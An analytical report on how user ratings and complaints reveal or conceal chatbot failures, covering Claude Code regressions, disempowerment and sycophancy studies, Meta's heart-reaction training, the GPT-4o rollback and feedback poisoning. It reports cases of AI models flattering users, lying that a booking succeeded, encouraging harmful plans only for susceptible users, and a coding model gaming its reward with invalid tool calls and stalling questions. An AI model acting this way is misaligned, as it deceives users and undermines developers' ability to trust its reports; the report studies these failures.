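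Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes of the complaints. On 4 March the company lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

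Anthropic had started investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug harder to find. The engineers found the harm from the length limit when they removed lines from Claude's instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic thanked users who had sent feedback through the product or posted examples that others could reproduce.

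The inquiry confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but not that Anthropic had done it to save computing power. The company denied this and said it wanted to reduce delays and help customers stay within their usage limits, but outsiders can't check its motives. Its explanation is also incomplete if Laurenzo was right that the decline began in February, because all three changes came later.

In November 2026 users made a more serious accusation. Pietro Schirano, a software developer, wrote that Claude would try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage" (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had limited some research skills during training.

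Schirano also wrote that Claude would admit to "a mistake". Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that such an apology is not evidence of anything. He also explains that many researchers distrust Anthropic's denial because the company had announced hidden limits on some AI research for an earlier model, Fable 5, and dropped the plan after criticism. That history makes the suspicion reasonable, but may also lead users to interpret ordinary mistakes as sabotage. A better test would give Claude the same coding task many times, describing it as AI research in half the attempts and as ordinary software work in the rest.

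### Coordinated and false reports

False reports can have a large effect when few real failures get reported. At a reporting rate of 0.5 percent, 250 genuine reports represent 50,000 failures. If a group adds 250 false ones, an analyst who applies the same rate to all 500 will estimate 100,000 failures.

VAERS follows up serious cases and warns that knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses software to find VigiBase reports so similar that they may describe the same case. These checks are imperfect, because following up takes time and two patients can have very similar reactions.

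AI developers can often check a report more directly by linking it to the conversation it describes. OpenAI's improved feedback command let engineers trace a Codex conversation to the hardware that processed it. Such a check would catch a fake screenshot but not a bad answer that the user deliberately provoked, so engineers also have to read the user's messages.

Coordinated reports can be true. The users who posted about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 were copying each other's experiments, but the model had changed. A developer can group similar reports and investigate them together, since deleting every report that resembles another may delete evidence of a common fault.

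### Reading incident counts as public health data

Health agencies also work with incomplete counts, because many infected people never take a test. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) proposes monitoring AI incidents in a similar way. Analysts would correct for reporting delays and media attention, and divide the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Experts would then use the results to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

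The researchers tested the statistical part on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. These reports provide a check on the news-based AI Incident Database. The monthly numbers from the two sources correlated at only 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases to each source separately, the phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

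The number of incidents in the news stayed roughly level while companies drove more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. The evidence is weak because the downward trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and because it relies on the same news reports of incidents that barely tracked the collisions companies had to report.

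Expert judgment does not fully solve the problem. In their demonstration, the researchers assumed that companies would rarely make their cars less safe, so they attributed changes in incidents mainly to changes in driving. That assumption may be reasonable, but it presupposes an answer to whether the cars became more dangerous.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for exposure, the increase appeared to begin in March 2022. That date is uncertain because a programmer can bookmark a project without making a deepfake, and one person can use it to make thousands. The researchers say the phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk itself.

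Chatbot developers can measure exposure much better because they can count conversations, but the total number of weekly users is too broad a measure for most safety questions. To tell whether a rise in complaints about medication advice comes from more use, an analyst needs to know how many conversations were about medication in each period.

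## Do users rate harmful answers badly?

Users may not complain about a harmful answer, either because they can't tell that it is wrong or because they like it. The learners who missed most of a statistics tutor's planted errors couldn't tell, and showing them the correct answers would probably change their ratings. A man who asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister may like hearing that he was, and he might rate the chatbot just as highly after hearing her side. A developer that looks only at thumbs-down ratings will miss both kinds of failure.

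### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The best evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of Claude by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next, the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

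| Form | What happens | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude endorses or supplies false beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | A user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | A user has Claude decide about career, relationships and daily routine | 1 in 6,000 |

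The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying logs, to analyse a sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded largely irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at the sample's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

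The researchers checked Opus's severity ratings against a human's on 50 conversations. Opus chose the same level 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. This is a weak check on rare categories. The rate of 1 in 1,300 implies about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion in the sample. If Opus had wrongly rated as severe only 0.7 percent of the conversations it read, about 770 of those cases would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations could not rule that out.

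### How users rated these conversations

The ratings come from a different sample, 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of them a thumbs-up. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than that, so fewer than about one in five got a thumbs-down. The paper shows their exact rates only in a chart.

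The pattern reversed for action distortion when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's output. These conversations got a thumbs-up much less often than average. Anthropic's summary of the study describes users who sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic interests or relatives, then wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. Ratings were also low when users seemed to have adopted moral judgments from Claude that weren't their own. That result is less certain, because the researchers had found no confirmed example to check the classifier against.

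Reality distortion was the exception, because users who appeared to have adopted a false belief from the conversation still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most continued to believe what Claude had confirmed.

Part of the drop in ratings for regretted actions comes from how the researchers identified those actions. Their classifier looked for expressions of regret, so it selected users who were already complaining in the chat. It would miss someone who regretted a message a week later and never returned to the conversation. The low ratings suggest that users who feel regret may express it with the rating button, but they don't measure how many harmed users ever feel regret or come back to rate.

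### Do the high ratings mean that users like being disempowered?

Timing may distort these ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to between 73 and 76 percent of rated conversations in the last three months of 2024, but to 84 percent in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common over that period, so a larger share of them come from months when users rated everything more highly. If they were twice as common from April 2025 on as before, and users rated them the same as other conversations in the same month, their thumbs-up rate would still be about one percentage point above the average. The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, but they don't mention comparing conversations within months.

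Because ratings are voluntary, the difference could also come from who chose to rate. Suppose 90 percent of users are satisfied with each kind of conversation. If dissatisfied users are 2.25 times as likely as satisfied users to rate ordinary conversations, 80 percent of those ratings will be thumbs-up. If both groups are equally likely to rate disempowering conversations, the share for those will be 90 percent. This could happen if people whose code crashes give a thumbs-down, while people disappointed by advice about a breakup leave without rating.

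The ratings also don't show what users would have thought of a different answer. A user may press thumbs-up after a long conversation because Claude was kind or wrote a good letter, despite the part that the classifier flagged. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ratings of alternative answers, but argue that if users noticed disempowerment and disliked it, the ratings should still reflect that.

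It is also possible that nothing went wrong, because the classifier measures only potential harm. The researchers allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In one of their invented examples, an overwhelmed user with a report due hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers classify the first answer as supporting disempowerment, though many people would find it more helpful.

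That example comes from a test of a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can supply the reward signal in training. The researchers checked whether Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favoured disempowering ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger groups of those answers.

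The share of disempowering answers among those the preference model picked barely changed as the groups grew. A consistent preference for or against such answers would have raised or lowered the share, because larger groups gave the model more to choose from. In the example of the hungry user, the model scored the direct answer at 0.838 and the other at −0.139, but it had no such consistent preference across the whole set. The thumbs-up ratings suggest that users favor disempowering answers, whereas the preference model neither favored nor discouraged them. The labels were noisy, and some depended only on whether Claude had added a phrase such as "but you know best".

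### The rise after May 2025

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025. The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the researchers doubt that the new models alone explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

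The researchers caution that more vulnerable users may have started rating conversations, or that users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Better models may also have given users fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the feedback.

The monthly ratings allow a rough estimate of how much that last explanation could account for. Thumbs-down fell from about 26 percent of ratings in late 2024 to 16 percent in October 2025. If the whole change came from fewer complaints about basic failures, and the numbers of thumbs-up ratings and disempowering conversations stayed the same, total ratings would fall by about 12 percent. Disempowering conversations would then rise from, say, 3 percent of the feedback to 3.4 percent. The researchers describe the increase around June as sharp, so it probably had other causes too.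 To find out whether disempowerment increased in ordinary use, Anthropic would need random samples of all conversations from both periods.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can show whether agreement itself raises ratings, because researchers assign the answers at random. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. They then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

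The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing answer compared with the disagreeing one, in points on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
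| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of the messages after a disagreeing answer, but in 50 percent after an agreeing one. A friendlier tone did not change the effect on participants' judgment. In the second experiment, participants trusted an answer less when the researchers said it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

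Participants seem to have had both reasons not to complain. They liked agreement, and many did not recognise it as flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covered the first and third experiments, participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the disagreeing one. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to complain about it.

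The difference in rated quality was modest. It was about 9 percent in the live chat, which implies that the disagreeing chatbot still scored roughly 5 out of 7. Many people will apparently accept criticism from a chatbot. But if two versions of a chatbot differ mainly in how often they agree with users, even a half-point difference in ratings could make the more flattering version look better.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from liking agreement and how much from disliking disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral answers, but found that people often took them as support. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants brought their own conflicts, so the disapproving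 version must sometimes have criticised someone who had done nothing wrong, and would then have deserved a low rating. The experiments also measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later made peace.

Users may also object to good answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Automated graders found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Conversations with pushback are probably longer, which gives Claude more chances to flatter, so the objections may not explain the whole difference. But if a user objects to a fair answer and Claude then gives in, the failure is Claude's later answer, not the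 one the user objected to.

Sycophancy can become less common even if users still like it. In a test on conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships. GPT-4o, the model in the live chat experiment, is older than both. So the experiments are better evidence of how people respond to flattery than of how often current chatbots flatter.

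### Would a later rating be more accurate?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed early on that approval and accuracy can diverge. After training on human approval, a model became better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers. When the researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, it became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. When it answered questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves as unsure. Those tasks had known correct answers, but the newer studies of Claude and of flattering advice found that people also approve of questionable answers about their own lives, where there may be no correct answer to check against.

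Waiting might help because an immediate rating is partly a prediction. A user who rates a draft message to a partner is guessing how the partner will react, and the chatbot's confidence may have influenced that guess. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after they have seen a simulation of what happens next. According to its theoretical analysis, training on this kind of feedback generally serves people better than training on immediate ratings. But if the simulation wrongly shows the partner welcoming the message, the user will still approve of bad advice.

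Judging advice by its real outcomes avoids that problem, and Anthropic has proposed following up with people after they receive guidance. A rating a week later would help most when the user can see a result and connect it to the advice, such as an angry reply to a message Claude wrote. It could also correct low ratings of good advice that was unwelcome at first. A user who disliked being told to apologise might rate that answer more highly after the apology worked.

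Later ratings would still be open to nonresponse bias. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that a chatbot drafted and 300 of them regret it. If a fifth of those with regrets and a fifth of those without answer a follow-up question, about 30 percent of the replies will express regret. If only 5 percent of those with regrets answer, perhaps because they have stopped using the chatbot, and a fifth of the others still do, the figure falls to about 10 percent.

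Waiting to ask for a rating does little good if the user still believes something false. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations well, and another week might only have given them time to find more supposed evidence. The man who stopped speaking to his sister may also remember the chatbot's advice as good, because if it persuades him not to call her, he never learns how she would have responded. To find such failures, a developer needs reviewers who can check the answer against the facts and notice when the user has told only one side of the story.

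## What happens when user feedback also trains the model?

A flattering answer that users like does limited damage if the developer only reads users' ratings, but if the developer also trains on them, the next version of the model will probably give more such answers. Training on the ratings also makes them less useful for finding failures, because it teaches the model to produce answers that people rate well.

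### From a button to a reward signal

The developer first logs each rating with its conversation. Users leave most answers unrated, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict from a conversation how likely the user is to press thumbs-up. The reward model can score any answer, including those no user has seen. The chatbot then writes several answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make the high-scoring ones more likely, repeating this process many thousands of times.

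A thumbs-up doesn't include a reason, so the reward model learns to favor whatever tends to accompany good ratings, which may be accuracy, a friendly tone or agreement with the user. How much training increases each of these depends on how much users value it and how easy it is to increase.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 50 percent of answers that are neither accurate nor agreeable. Accuracy raises that rate by 20 percentage points, and agreement raises it by 10. One round of training can make either another 1 percent of answers accurate or another 10 percent agreeable, because agreeing often takes only a change of wording, while accuracy may take knowledge the model lacks.

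| | Added chance of a thumbs-up | Extra answers per round of training | Gain in thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 points | 1 in 100 | 0.2 points |
| Agreement | 10 points | 10 in 100 | 1 point |

Users in this example value accuracy twice as much as agreement, but training gains five times as much by increasing agreement.

Users can also reward accuracy only when they recognise it. Learners reported about 15 percent of the errors that researchers planted in a statistics tutor. If chatbot users recognised accuracy only that often, it would raise the thumbs-up rate by 3 percentage points instead of 20. Mistaken users would then give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of wrong answers that agreed with them and 53 percent of correct answers that contradicted them.

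### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method of which training on user ratings is one form.) If every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer gets another, their result reduces to

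new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ)

Δ is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and Δ is 0.5, training with β = 2 raises that rate to 40 percent, and β = 4 raises it to 65 percent. If the model had agreed only 1 percent of the time, β = 2 would raise the rate to just under 3 percent, so a model that rarely endorses the belief before training changes little. When Δ is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

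Real answers vary in score, so strong training can make a model agree with users more even if corrections score higher on average. This can happen when a few flattering answers have extremely high scores.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore increase agreement with users' mistakes on some questions while reducing it on others.

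These reward models were not trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's own users, who may be more biased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as is always the case with a thumbs button, because that person is likely to share the mistake.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question. The base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every later version gave up correct answers more often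 than its base model did.

Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. A developer that stopped training on ratings would therefore still have some sycophancy.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The best public evidence on training with real user feedback comes from Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart, but the chatbot had so many users that this was enough for training. Hearts were chosen partly because they were easy to interpret and predicted whether people came back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was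 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. But a signal that predicts return visits has no particular connection to whether the answers are true.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But it distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal.

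The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version's reward also included helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
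| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised hearts by 28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 percent. The smaller weight raised them by 9.7 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 19 percent. Both intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

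Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. With the larger weight, the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it answered each message with another goodbye. People often gave friendly farewells a heart, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

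The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. If the extra goodbyes were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which is much harder to classify as a failure.

The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well after this training. With the smaller weight, its average score rose by 18 percent and actual hearts rose by 10 percent. With the larger weight, the increases were 33 and 28 percent. Han and colleagues had generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated, but a higher score no longer meant a more helpful chatbot.

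### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in a product that, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using each week. The company gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, a week after the release.

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

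Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though by the company's account they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

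The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning from staff. It says the new version won the A/B tests because people came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's behaviour advised against releasing it because they found it too sycophantic. Although the two accounts disagree about what the staff said, in both the company gave more weight to the numbers than to the staff's doubts.

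The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained publicly about fawning answers. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

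Users' ratings had favoured the update, but their written comments exposed its excessive praise. One reason may be that a rating applies to a single answer. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may well be pleased, but they have less reason to be once they see that the chatbot praises everyone's plans, including deliberately ridiculous ones. Users in the A/B test mostly saw only their own conversations, whereas people on social media could compare examples.

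The A/B test was also a weak check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

It is still uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change may have contributed. Its account includes no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test. Meta's experiment is better evidence of what a feedback signal does by itself, because the rest of the training was the same.

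### What fewer complaints can mean after training

Suppose a chatbot fails in 20,000 of its million conversations in a month, and users give a thumbs-down to 3 percent of those failures. The developer trains the model on the ratings, and the next month users give half as many thumbs-down. Each of the last three rows of the table would explain the drop.

| | Failures | Share that get a thumbs-down | Thumbs-down |
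|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Failures became rarer | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Failures became more pleasing or harder to see | 20,000 | 1.5% | 300 |
| Failures became more common and much harder to see | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |

Training on user ratings pushes a model directly towards responses that draw fewer objections, and making a mistake harder to notice can reduce objections just as removing it can. Publicity or a new report form can also change the share of failures that people report, but neither systematically pushes towards fewer objections.

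*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding assistant, on users' responses to it. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from live use, turns users' responses into a reward signal, updates the model, runs separate tests and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

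Training also exposed gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so they never counted against the model. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

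At another point, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. A single such question looks sensible, so a user would have little reason to complain. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code that doesn't run. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is in doubt, since in both of their examples the reward left out something users wanted.

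Even a genuine improvement in a measure can be hard to interpret. Cursor reported that after live training, an earlier model that suggests code as the user types made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. With the same amount of use, people would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had accepted 25 of every 100, they would now accept about 25 of 79. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54, which would help users who find them distracting, but the model would not be supplying a larger number of useful suggestions.

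Complaints can also rise when a developer reduces a failure that users like. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that early measurements on live traffic showed less sycophancy than with GPT-4o, with a drop of 69 percent in its prevalence among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The release still drew a backlash. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* links this reaction to the strong feelings that even users without delusions can develop about a chatbot. Some of the complaints may have been about real faults in GPT-5, but their number would have been a poor guide to whether sycophancy had increased.

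### Training on a few susceptible or hostile users

A small group of users can influence training even if everyone else rates sensibly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in an early experiment with simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

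In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Susceptible users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them, and the others gave one for sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their user descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly.

Such a small share was enough because a model that can tell susceptible users from the rest can encourage them without lowering its ratings from anyone else. If susceptible users approved only of encouragement and the rest only of sound advice, giving everyone sound advice would please 98 percent of users. Encouraging only the other 2 percent would please everyone, so training would favor it.

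In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. A real traveller would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but might already have given the chatbot a thumbs-up.

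The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 percent of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the scores were the same as the original model's. To detect the problem, a general test would have to include users like those the model had learned to single out.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, this filtering replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to steer the user away from it, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

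The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can identify them, but it doesn't measure how many there are. The researchers got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small and old by current standards. A later study of real conversations makes it more plausible that some users approve of harmful answers, since Claude's users gave unusually high ratings to conversations that could leave them disempowered. Neither that study nor Meta's tested whether training on feedback had taught a chatbot to treat susceptible people differently.

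Some people may also rate dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user with no special access could use ordinary feedback to make lasting changes to a model for all users, including changes to what it presented as fact. A false complaint can waste an investigator's time or inflate a count, but a false rating used in training can cause new failures. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how much each account contributes and by checking the content of highly rated answers before training on them, since a high rating doesn't show that an answer is true.

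### Limits on the feedback signal

The simplest protection is to give user feedback little weight. Han and colleagues found a weight of 0.1 to be a reasonable compromise, because that version gained hearts without the repeated goodbyes. It still said "bye" almost three times as often as the version without hearts, and its helpfulness score fell slightly. A weight that is safe for one signal or model may be too high for another, so a developer has to train and compare several versions.

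Han and colleagues suggest that it might be better to reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. With a minimum helpfulness score, a pointless goodbye would get no reward, however many hearts it attracted. They left this method for future work, and it would protect only against faults that the helpfulness score can detect.

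Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.5 more than corrections. Subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing answers would keep agreement at its original 20 percent and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. Their proof concerns an idealised form of training, and the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. People often endorse a view by choosing which facts to mention, and a detector may miss that, in which case training would favour the kinds of agreement the detector misses. The penalty also prevents only an increase in sycophancy, so a model that was sycophantic beforehand would remain so.

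### Separate tests for sycophancy

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Sycophancy tests don't depend on what users like, but their results vary a lot with how the simulated user behaves.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who was wrong and never gave in. It argued with four commercial models for up to 25 turns about either a false belief or a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's view as true.

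| | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false belief figures include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, though a human reviewer agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts sampled. Few people would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. They do show that a model that passes a short test can fail a longer one.

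Pressure can also take different forms. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven leading models for moral verdicts and then had the user object. When the user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user expressed only mild doubt, the increase was 4 points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points after an opposite opinion and 22 after mild doubt. Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under doubt. A developer that tested with only one kind of objection could therefore easily choose the wrong version.

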